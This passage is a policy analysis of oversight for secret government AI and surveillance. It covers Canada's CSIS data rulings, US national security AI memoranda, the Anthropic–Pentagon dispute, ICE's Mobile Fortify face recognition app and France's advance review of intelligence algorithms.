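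The government did not appeal, as Goodale (2016) announced in *Statement by Public Safety Minister Ralph Goodale* when the redacted ruling came out in November. CSIS halted all access to the data and all analysis of it (CSIS, 2016), and Goodale asked SIRC to supervise how CSIS managed it. Noël had considered ordering CSIS to destroy the data but didn't, because he wasn't sure he had the power and had heard no arguments on the point. He accepted that the data had produced some useful leads, and suggested that Canadians debate whether the 1984 law still suited the service.

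Parliament changed the law with the National Security Act, 2017, passed in 2019, which also created NSIRA and the post of Intelligence Commissioner. CSIS may now keep collections of personal data that don't relate directly to a threat, but only with outside approval. For data mainly about Canadians, the minister decides which classes CSIS may collect, the Intelligence Commissioner must approve those classes, and a Federal Court judge must authorise CSIS to keep each dataset. Noël became Intelligence Commissioner in 2022.

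As with Europol, legislators responded to a finding of unlawful data retention by making some retention lawful. Canada's approach seems better to me because the law that gave the agency this power also lets a judge refuse the retention of any Canadian dataset.

The act also requires CSIS to file the relevant part of an NSIRA report with the Federal Court if NSIRA finds that CSIS may have searched or analysed a Canadian dataset unlawfully. The court can then issue an order. In 2015, SIRC had no such way to bring a finding before the court and depended on a judge reading its annual report. But the requirement covers only CSIS's Canadian datasets. If the AI review finds a fault in the RCMP's face matching or the border agency's risk scores, NSIRA can recommend a correction and publish what secrecy allows, but the correction depends on the minister's agreement.

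## US national security AI and the rules outside the public inventory

The United States has no single review body like Canada's NSIRA, and its public AI inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and every national security system. In October 2024 President Biden made agencies keep an internal list of their riskiest national security AI. President Trump rescinded that rule in June 2026 and ordered a new policy, which has no known public version.

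### What agencies may leave out

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the inventory. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* fully exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence community, which includes the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and smaller offices inside civilian departments such as Homeland Security and the Treasury. Other agencies must report their AI, except for some research and any AI that is part of a national security system.

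The Pentagon is exempt as an organisation, so the public inventory omits its software for screening job applicants as well as its software for finding targets in drone footage. Agencies can waive a safeguard for a high-impact system, but OMB's table of duties exempts only the intelligence community from publishing summaries of those waivers. The Pentagon therefore seems to be required to explain publicly each safeguard it waives under the ordinary rules, even though it does not have to list the systems it uses.

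Agencies have also left out law enforcement programmes that they considered sensitive, a practice that drew criticism in 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had rated the Justice Department as compliant with the inventory rules, although the department itself had decided which programmes were too sensitive to list. Such a rating does not show that the department's decisions were sound.

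The 2025 guidance no longer lets agencies leave "sensitive law enforcement" tools out of the inventory they send to OMB. An agency must report each tool and mark whether to withhold it from the public version. It may withhold whatever it could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act, which protects investigative techniques if disclosure could help people evade the law.

This improves on the British standard, which uses a similar test but doesn't require agencies to give anyone a list of the omitted tools. OMB also forbids agencies to withhold an entry to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, agencies must publish the rest. But they don't have to publish how many entries they have withheld, and OMB belongs to the same administration as the agencies it checks.

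An agency that classes a system as part of a national security system doesn't have to report it even to OMB. If Homeland Security had classed its face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, that way, neither OMB nor the public would have received an inventory entry for it.

### The internal list of 2024

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024 set rules for these unlisted systems, with details in the accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*.

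The framework presumed that using a model on a classified network to label travellers as suspected terrorists was high-impact. Before using the model this way, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and risks, test the model in realistic conditions and look for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Where practicable, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate it. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it.

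The agency then had to enter the model in an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, describing the risks and how it was managing them. The inventory went to the president's national security adviser. It was a non-public register, like the EU's, but authorities independent of the police can read the EU's register. The national security adviser works for the president and may well want the agencies to use more AI.

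The framework did not require agencies to publish the inventory or send it to Congress. Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, proposed in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that agencies review the inventory for declassification or publish unclassified summaries. Patel pointed out that the FBI and Homeland Security already publish similar information about some of their other systems.

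Some of the framework's rules were weaker than they appeared. Several bans covered only "unlawful" conduct, which was already prohibited, or decisions based "solely" on one kind of information. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would seriously impede critical operations. Patel notes that the same officers were responsible for promoting AI. But they had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the total number of waivers every year.

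### What replaced it

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to adopt AI faster and leaves most of the safeguards to later documents.

| Subject | Framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine, including profiling people solely for exercising their rights, inferring religion from biometrics alone, and making final decisions on asylum | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
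| High-impact list | A definition, plus seven kinds of use presumed to be high-impact | None |
| Internal inventory | Annual, sent to the national security adviser | None |
| Risk assessment | Written assessment of benefits and risks, realistic testing and a check for bias, all before use | Testing of security and performance, with standard methods due in October 2026 |
| Oversight officials | A chief AI officer, a governance board, and officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties | Commanders and agency heads are accountable; no specialist posts |
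| Reporting | Annual oversight report, public as far as secrecy allows; annual public count of waivers | Exceptions to the rules on vendors go to two White House advisers; a later policy is to cover other reporting |

Under NSPM-11, the agency with the traveller model must still respect the Constitution and privacy law and test whether the model works reliably. But the memorandum doesn't require it to assess whom a wrong label would harm, or to put the model on any list. Privacy and civil liberties officers keep their statutory duties, but they no longer have the framework's instructions on what to look for in AI.

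Neither document gives anyone a right to sue. Both are presidential policy, so a president can end the duties they place on agencies.

### The policy due in September

NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from across the government, until 3 September 2026 (90 days) to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy had to include "implementation and reporting requirements". A classified annex on sensitive issues was due the same day.

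No public version of the annex or the policy is known. Officials may still have met the deadline, because the annex is secret by design and the policy may be in force without being published. But outsiders can't tell whether the agencies currently have to keep any internal inventory.

The new policy could restore much of the 2024 framework that Trump rescinded if it closely follows the rules for ordinary federal AI. NSPM-11 calls for it to be as consistent with those rules as possible, "to the extent appropriate". The rules include an annual inventory and, for high-impact systems, impact assessments and testing before use. However, the committee may not be the ideal author of the policy. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which sets out the committee's structure, it deals with cybersecurity, and securing systems against hackers takes different skills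 from protecting people from harm caused by AI.

In the meantime, agencies may still be following internal policies they wrote under NSM-25. NSPM-11 directs them to update these policies once the new guidance is out, but does not itself cancel them.

### The argument over NSPM-11

The administration complained mainly that earlier rules slowed agencies down while rival countries adopted military AI with little regard for civil liberties. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, also says NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The administration prefers to use the ordinary chain of command to hold commanders and agency heads responsible for how they use AI.

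Some former officials who might have been expected to object to Trump's memo on national security AI think the change is modest. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, finds more continuity than change in the memo (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations). He agrees that humans in the chain of command should be accountable, but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the principle. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also saw no "dramatic break", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

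EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum tells agencies to respect rights without telling them how. EPIC also criticises its references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. The memorandum can't repeal those protections, and it also requires agencies to respect the Constitution, but its wording gives poor guidance to officials who use models to screen immigrants. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed.

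Horowitz and EPIC disagree less than they seem to. The general principles have changed little, as Horowitz argues, but the lists, assessments and annual reports that overseers need are gone, at least for now. An inspector general who wants to audit an agency's riskiest models could have started with the 2024 inventory, but now has to identify the models first. Commanders may be fully accountable in principle, but no one can hold them to account for a model's failure without knowing about it.

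### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and in a 2025 book that AI makes secret government harder to supervise, even for people with security clearances. National security decisions are already a black box to most outsiders because they are classified. Many AI systems are also a black box to their own users, who can't see how the system reached a recommendation. When an agency uses such a system in secret, even the officials making the decision can't fully explain it.

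Government lawyers have trouble judging whether a tool is lawful if a contractor trained it on data they can't trace. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* describes this as a shift of power from agency lawyers to engineers. Members of Congress may not know that an intelligence report relied on AI, or that an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

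Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law, that would require the president to approve the riskiest uses. She also suggests regular reports to Congress and a joint committee with permanent expert staff. Patel supports more reporting but thinks it would be harder to decide what to report than it is for covert operations, which are distinct events that the president can approve and report. A model that helps run a battlefield may work around the clock and produce thousands of outputs, and Congress would have to decide which of them count as reportable.

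Deeks expects judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to ask about a system's training data and error rates when the government wants to use AI to support a surveillance application. Patel isn't sure they would, and suggests that Congress require the disclosure. The Canadian case supports Patel's doubt, because the Federal Court there allowed CSIS to collect communications for years without learning how the agency's data analysis centre used the associated data.

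### Companies, allies and local governments as checks

In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks also argued that technology companies, foreign allies, and states and localities can check the federal government's secret operations on the public's behalf. They sometimes receive classified information, and the government needs their cooperation. Unlike leakers, they can object without revealing secrets.

Deeks (2020), in *Can Tech Companies and Local Governments Mitigate Abuses of Government Secrecy?*, explains how this works in cybersecurity. When the government warns a company about a foreign hacking campaign and wants it to act, the company can compare the warning with its own data on attacks and ask for more evidence. Google, for instance, discovered Chinese intrusions into American companies in 2010 and told the government. Companies have good reason to check, because acting on bad intelligence would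 hurt their customers and their reputation. Local election officials similarly want accurate warnings because they have to keep their own voting machines secure.

Allies have a different kind of leverage because they can refuse to take part in joint operations or to share intelligence. They may also see which tools American forces use in those operations. NSPM-11 directs the State Department to work with allies on threats from foreign AI, so it gives them no new information about American systems.

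Deeks acknowledges that these outsiders won't always help. They have the strongest reason to speak up when the threat in question would harm them, which is often not the case with surveillance AI. If a model wrongly labels a traveller as a terrorist, the traveller is harmed, while the vendor still gets paid and may never hear about the mistake. The traveller's home city might object, but it would first have to know about the model.

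Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain the agencies. The companies have lobbied for the government to use more AI in national security and warned that regulation would hold back innovation. Vendors can also make secret systems harder to understand by misrepresenting how well a product works or refusing to share its training data. A vendor did challenge the Pentagon seven months after Patel's review.

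### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model the government authorised for classified networks. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Breaking Defense writes that in February 2026 Anthropic raised questions about reports that the military had used Claude in planning attacks on Venezuela and Iran.

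In negotiations over the contract's limits, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes a government-wide ban on the company's tools and a six-month transition for the Pentagon.

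Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

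The dispute gives Deeks's theory some support. A vendor was willing to risk a large contract over how the government might use its product, which Patel had thought unlikely. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, Anthropic also set off a fire alarm, because the public learned from the dispute that the military was using a commercial chatbot's underlying model on classified networks and wanted no contractual limits beyond the law. The inventory would never have revealed this, because the Pentagon is exempt from it.

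The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned what the Pentagon might do under the contract, and neither side's case established that the Pentagon had used Claude for unlawful surveillance. It is also unclear how much Anthropic could see of the military's use of its model. A company that learns of a use from the press is no better placed to oversee it than other readers, except that it can threaten to withdraw its product.

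That threat had limited force because Anthropic could withhold Claude from the military but couldn't prevent it from doing the same work with another model. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet. A vendor has more leverage when its product is hard to replace. Breaking Defense reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's more advanced Claude Mythos in June, while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of the company's other models.

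The appeals court's reasoning makes vendors' position more difficult. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Vendors rely largely on control over their own models to enforce limits on how they are used. If the government can treat that control as a security risk, a vendor that threatens to use it may lose its access altogether.

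### Vendor control under NSPM-11

NSPM-11 makes the Pentagon's position in the dispute general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company has the "capability" to block, disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A company's promise not to switch a system off is therefore not enough.

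Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. The agency may terminate for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense suggests such an exception could cover the NSA's use of Mythos.

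There is a good case for banning suppliers from disabling systems. Soldiers should not lose a system during an operation because an unelected supplier disapproves of it. An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical in which a different administration takes office in 2029 and its AI supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who sympathise with Anthropic would presumably want that administration to be able to find another supplier.

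It is less clear whether the memorandum also rules out written limits on use, such as the two that Anthropic wanted. A clause against domestic mass surveillance doesn't give a company the technical means to stop it. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause". Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, also thought the effect would depend on the wording of each contract. Even if the memorandum allows such limits, companies that know about Anthropic's experience may not ask for them.

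The termination rule could also protect the public, because the policies that vendors must respect include the ban on unlawful surveillance. An agency could drop a company for repeatedly helping with such surveillance, but this seems unlikely because the agency would be punishing the company for a service that the agency itself had bought.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz that the dispute did not settle whether the vendor, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. He thinks Congress should set the limits in legislation. A University of Oxford commentary (2026) attributes the dispute to gaps in the government's own rules, which companies had tried to fill with usage policies. Companies can change those policies at any time and have no duty to tell the public what they learn about secret programmes.

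A contract could still require a vendor to tell the department's inspector general if it sees signs that staff are using its model unlawfully. The clause should be compatible with NSPM-11 because it would give the company no power to switch anything off. The warning would go to someone with a security clearance and a duty to investigate.

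## Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app in the US public inventory

Mobile Fortify, the app that US immigration officers use to identify people by face or fingerprint, is listed in a public register, which makes it a useful comparison for the systems that registers leave out. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using the app in May 2025. Reporters revealed it after five weeks, and DHS listed it after eight months. The entry contained some damaging admissions. But ICE kept using the app past the deadline for completing its safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether it completed them in time.

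### How officers use the app

An officer photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency. CBP compares it with photographs in its Traveler Verification Service, which normally checks people entering or leaving the country. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips and search for the prints in the department's main biometric database. A match can show the person's name, date of birth, immigration file number and family relationships, and whether they may be a citizen or have overstayed a visa. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* takes these details from an internal privacy analysis. Officers can also see immigration judges' decisions, including deportation orders, according to a guide by Just Futures Law (2026), a legal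 organisation that has sued for records on immigration AI.

A function called "Super Query" reportedly extends the search to vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), senators asked ICE about the function and named the FBI's national crime database as one of its sources.

The app has access to 200 million images, according to leaked user manuals described in SAN's *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion for the government databases behind it. The United States has about 340 million people, so the higher total must include many foreign travellers, several pictures of the same people, or both.

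By January 2026 officers had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to officials quoted in MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Bloomberg found that agents had used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. People can't refuse a scan, and CBP keeps each photograph and fingerprint for 15 years, even if it matches nobody or belongs to a US citizen.

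The main dispute is over how much weight officers give to a match. EPIC (2025) and more than 20 other organisations wrote to the department's chief privacy officer, objecting that ICE agents could apparently treat a match as conclusive proof of someone's immigration status, even when other evidence contradicted it. A 2023 DHS directive forbids using face recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement action, and the organisations asked whether it was still in force. They also pointed out that CBP, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

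Tech Policy Press describes a woman whom the app misidentified twice. EPIC's letter cites another case, in which ICE said biometrics had confirmed that a US citizen could be deported. That case dates from April 2025, a month before ICE's official start date for the app, so it is better evidence of how ICE treats biometric matches than of how well Mobile Fortify works.

### The assessment that should have come first

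Before officers began using the app, DHS examined its effect on privacy only in a preliminary analysis meant to determine whether a full assessment was needed. Biometric Update dates the document to February 2025, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* lists it under 1 February, but EPIC's letter dates it to 12 May, eight days before the launch.

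The analysis concluded that the app required a privacy impact assessment and a public notice describing the records. But the privacy officers of ICE and CBP decided that existing documents were sufficient. One was a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database, which covers biometrics from people ICE is investigating or trying to remove from the country. Officers can use Mobile Fortify to photograph any passer-by, so the 2019 assessment doesn't cover the app's most controversial use.

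Under the E-Government Act of 2002, agencies must analyse the privacy risks of new systems before launching them. Mackler (2026) argues in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that DHS has treated this duty as paperwork to complete after launch. Mackler proposes suspending any system that lacks a completed, published assessment, which would not need a new law.

In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, set separate rules for the AI itself. Agencies must adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, training for operators, a fail-safe and a way to appeal decisions. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or "safely discontinue" the system.

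ICE launched Mobile Fortify within two months of that memorandum. The long deadline allowed an agency to start using a high-impact system and spend most of a year on the safeguards. DHS had therefore not yet missed the deadline when it disclosed the unfinished work in January 2026, but officers have already scanned 100,000 faces, so it is too late to test the app "before deployment".

### The entries of January 2026

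DHS published separate entries for ICE and CBP on 28 January 2026 and classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact in both. In its entry, ICE marked the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress". DHS left the app's potential impacts blank because ICE was going to identify them during the impact assessment.

ICE stated that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the AI models behind the app. According to MeriTalk, Democratic lawmakers had asked in the autumn whether and how ICE had tested the app. ICE explained that CBP owns and operates the models and that the app only displays the results.

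That is a reasonable division of technical work, but a test for CBP's purposes may not show how well the software performs for ICE. A traveller at an airport stands still in good light and usually has a passport, while a person on the street may be moving or turning away and may carry no documents. Even if CBP had tested the models thoroughly at airports, somebody would still have to test them on pictures like those ICE officers take.

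Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* found no inventory entry describing how the app, CBP's databases and the department's vetting systems connect. Several CBP entries cover the same matching systems, so an error or a stored photograph could have consequences well beyond the original encounter.

DHS could have left the app out of its inventory, as it initially did with other AI uses. In February 2025 the department's inspector general found that DHS had initially omitted 66 AI uses from its mandatory reporting, including an ICE face recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Mackler cites internal records showing that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. DHS updated its inventory in July 2025, two months after Mobile Fortify launched, but FedScoop's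 *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counts the app among the additions made in January 2026.

### What happened at the deadline

DHS published no update by the 3 April 2026 deadline. It released a revised inventory in July, in a file dated 12 June. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards for high-impact systems. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, asked what had been happening with these systems between April and July.

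Mobile Fortify was still in use and still high-impact. ICE now answered the question about monitoring with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), but gave no monitoring results or performance rate. ICE repeated that it had not tested the models. It may have finished the safeguards before the deadline and reported this late, or it may have missed the deadline and kept using the app. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard.

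CBP had classed another app, Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, as high-impact and described its safeguards. In the revised inventory, it lowered the classification without giving a reason and deleted the descriptions. DHS also lowered the classification of a visa database with face recognition, but explained that officers use it as an advanced search function and don't base decisions principally on its output.

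ICE moved its licence plate tool from "deployed" back to "pilot", although the earlier inventory gave September 2025 as the date it became operational. Pilots don't have to meet the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration. ICE didn't explain the change, and it deleted all the safeguard fields, which had been marked "in progress". It may have cut back its use of the tool, but the inventory doesn't show this. The rules thus made it easier for agencies to relabel a system than to assess or stop it.

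Some revisions were more encouraging. The airport security agency reclassified one screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to estimate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. It also disclosed the supplier, risks and safeguards of a translation tool for immigration interviews, though officers had already been using the tool for a year.

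The classification matters more for systems that DHS never treated as high-impact. In January it listed 51 systems as high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". The second group includes ELITE, a tool made by the software company Palantir. ELITE extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help officers find people. DHS argues that it only supplies addresses, and that officers check them before deciding what to do.

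In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) thinks this defence underestimates how much a system's output influences the person reviewing it. Her best example is surveillance towers that detect people near the border and alert agents. DHS says the towers only report that something is there. But agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely determine where they go. An agent who arrives can correct a false alarm, but by then the AI has already caused the encounter.

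### The department's defence

DHS presents Mobile Fortify as a faster way for officers to identify people, which they have to do anyway. Officers often have little information about the person and would otherwise search several separate systems. In the inventory, ICE says the app speeds up identification and helps with immigration enforcement, investigations and protecting victims. MEAWW also lists reducing mistakes among ICE's reasons for adopting the app. For legal authority, the department relies on immigration statutes that allow officers to verify identity.

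A quick and accurate face search could prevent some mistakes, helping people who share a name with a wanted person or citizens who have left their documents at home. But the benefit depends on the error rate, which DHS has not published. If one use in 1,000 produced the wrong identity, 100,000 uses would mean 100 misidentifications, or 1,000 if the rate were one in 100. The benefit also depends on officers accepting other evidence when the app is wrong, which the 2023 directive would support if officers followed it.

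### Congress, the courts and the inspector general

Congress has mostly responded to the app by asking questions. After the first leak, members of a committee demanded to know the app's legal basis (404 Media, *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*), and the senators' letter followed in September 2025. No law restricting the app is known to have resulted. In February 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department's inventory contained the required information, but the finding did not cover whether individual systems worked. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

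No known court ruling has stopped ICE from using the app. Just Futures Law's guide cites a complaint that the Illinois attorney general filed in January 2026. EPIC's lawsuit of July 2026 concerns the Automated Targeting System, the database where CBP stores the app's photographs and fingerprints. Winning that case might not be enough to stop ICE. A federal judge wrote that ICE had probably violated more court orders in January 2026 alone than some agencies had "in their entire existence".

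The DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, opened an audit of the department's biometric and personal data on 4 February 2026, a week after DHS published the inventory. Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine had asked for an investigation of the department's surveillance purchases on 29 January. Cuffari (2026) told them the audit would examine how DHS collects, shares and secures data for immigration enforcement, and whether it follows the law. The audit should cover the 15-year storage of photographs, but perhaps not how often the app identifies the wrong person.

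No published report from that audit is known. The inspector general published findings on face recognition in October, but they concern airport screening. Cope and Ladun (2026) summarise the airport audit in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*. The inspector general's independence has also come into question. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers challenge ICE surveillance expansion as questions mount over DHS oversight* describes a dispute over a warning that the department's general counsel sent to the inspector general's office. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog that might also have examined the app, has lost too many members to do sustained work.

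### What the register added to the leaks

Leaks and internal documents had already made much of the story public.

| Fact about the app | Leaks and other documents | ICE's inventory entry |
|---|---|---|
| ICE uses it in the field | Leaked emails, June 2025 | Confirmed, January 2026 |
| How many images it can search | Leaked manuals, July 2025 | Missing |
| No right to refuse; 15-year storage | Internal privacy analysis, public by November 2025 | Missing |
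| Supplier of the matching technology | Unconfirmed | NEC |
| ICE did not test the models | Lawmakers had asked | Admitted |
| Safeguards still unfinished | Unknown | Admitted |
| Error rate | Unknown | Missing |

404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which drew on leaks, appeared on 26 June 2025, 37 days after the app's launch, while the inventory entry took 253 days. The leaked and internal documents also give a better explanation than the inventory of what happens to the people officers scan.

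The register was better at exposing what ICE had not done. A leaked manual can show how an app works, but it is unlikely to show that nobody has completed an impact assessment. The public inventory includes ICE's answer on whether it had completed one, so critics could quote the department itself, which is harder to dismiss than an anonymous source.

Publicity seems to have corrected little. ICE says it has set up monitoring, but it could have done so because of the approaching deadline rather than public criticism. It did not publicly suspend the app while it finished the safeguards, and there is no sign that it has published a separate privacy assessment or stopped storing citizens' photographs.

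A week before the date on the revised inventory, Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, revealed that ICE also planned to give an app that checks immigration status by face to possibly more than a thousand agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some local police already had access that month. OMB's inventory covers only federal agencies, so a city police force that uses the app doesn't have to add its own entry.

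## France's advance review of secret detection algorithms

French intelligence services use algorithms to search communications metadata for patterns that suggest a threat. No public register lists these algorithms, but French law requires an independent commission, the CNCTR (Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement), to examine each one before it runs. ICE, by contrast, put the less secretive Mobile Fortify into use before working on its safeguards.

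French surveillance normally starts with a target, but an algorithm searches the traffic of people whom nobody suspects. The commission therefore calls the technique an exception to the principle of targeted surveillance. Jourda's (2026) report for the Senate's law committee, *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire*, describes the algorithms as programs that apply fixed instructions based on the services' experience. They therefore seem simpler than most of what governments now call AI. That makes them easier to review, because an expert can't read a trained model the way they can read a list of rules.

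### How an algorithm gets approved

Only six intelligence services, including the domestic, foreign and military ones, may request an algorithm. Suppose the domestic service wants to find unknown people in touch with a terrorist recruiter. Its officers know from past cases that recruits tend to call certain numbers in a certain order and then change phones. They turn this pattern into parameters, such as a list of numbers and a maximum time between calls.

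The GIC (Groupement interministériel de contrôle), an office under the prime minister, runs the algorithm, so the service never handles the mass of data. Design takes about 18 months, and the commission takes part although the law doesn't require it to. It studies the settings and how the algorithm works. Its discussions with the service and the GIC lead to changes in the settings and sometimes in the underlying model of suspicious behaviour.

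The service then makes a formal request stating its purpose and reasons. *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), which rewrote the rules that August, gives the full commission 30 days to send the prime minister an opinion, or 45 if the algorithm uses web addresses. The prime minister decides, and the authorisation must specify the parameters. It lasts two months at first and four months after each renewal. Each renewal request must include the number of alerts and an analysis of how relevant they were.

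### If the commission objects

The commission's opinion isn't binding, but if the prime minister authorises an algorithm against its advice, the commission refers the case to a specialised panel of the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The algorithm can't run until the panel has ruled. Unlike the Dutch TIB and the US surveillance court, which can refuse permission themselves, the French commission needs the judges to agree with it.

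Until 2026 the commission had 72 hours to give its opinion on a new algorithm. If it missed the deadline, the law treated the opinion as given and the prime minister could go ahead. Jourda reports that the commission did not meet this deadline in practice because the algorithms were too complex. The government allowed seven days in its first draft of the new law, but the Council of State, which also advises on draft laws, persuaded it to allow more. Now, if the commission misses its deadline for a new algorithm, the Council of State must rule before the algorithm can run.

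This protection doesn't cover renewals. The commission has seven days to consider each renewal, and if it misses that deadline, the prime minister can renew the authorisation anyway. The law also bars the prime minister from citing urgency to run an algorithm before the Council of State has ruled. Read literally, that ban doesn't apply to the separate approval needed to identify a person the algorithm has flagged.

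### Checking an algorithm in use

The commission has permanent, complete and direct access to each algorithm while it runs. The 2026 law extended this access to all the data the algorithm analyses. Previously, the commission was guaranteed access only to the data collected after an alert.

The new access should help the commission see whether an algorithm is searching more widely than its authorisation allows. It will probably help less in finding threats that an algorithm missed, because the GIC must immediately destroy all data that didn't trigger an alert. That rule protects the many people whose traffic passes through the system, but it also means reviewers can't repeat a search on the same data with different settings.

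The services must also tell the commission about every change to an algorithm. Routine changes, such as updating a list of phone numbers, require only this notice. Larger changes require a new opinion. For example, the commission treats an algorithm with a new purpose as a new algorithm. The National Assembly wanted the law to require the full procedure at renewal for any "important" change. The Senate committee removed this clause because it feared that the services would have to wait weeks to update the web addresses used to spot a cyberattack, and the final law leaves it out. The commission therefore still decides case by case which changes need a new opinion. This is sensible for minor updates, but someone has to notice when many of them add up to a different algorithm.

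### From an alert to a name

When an algorithm flags a pattern, the service can learn who is behind it only if the prime minister or a delegate authorises the GIC to identify the person, after another opinion from the commission. The service then has 60 days to use the data before it must be destroyed.

This step lets the commission track the number of alerts and limits the damage if an algorithm malfunctions. Suppose an algorithm analyses the traffic of 50 million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and flags 90 of those 100 and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Even at that low error rate, it would produce about 5,000 false alerts, and fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be planning an attack. The commission would see thousands of requests for names and could object before the service learned any names.

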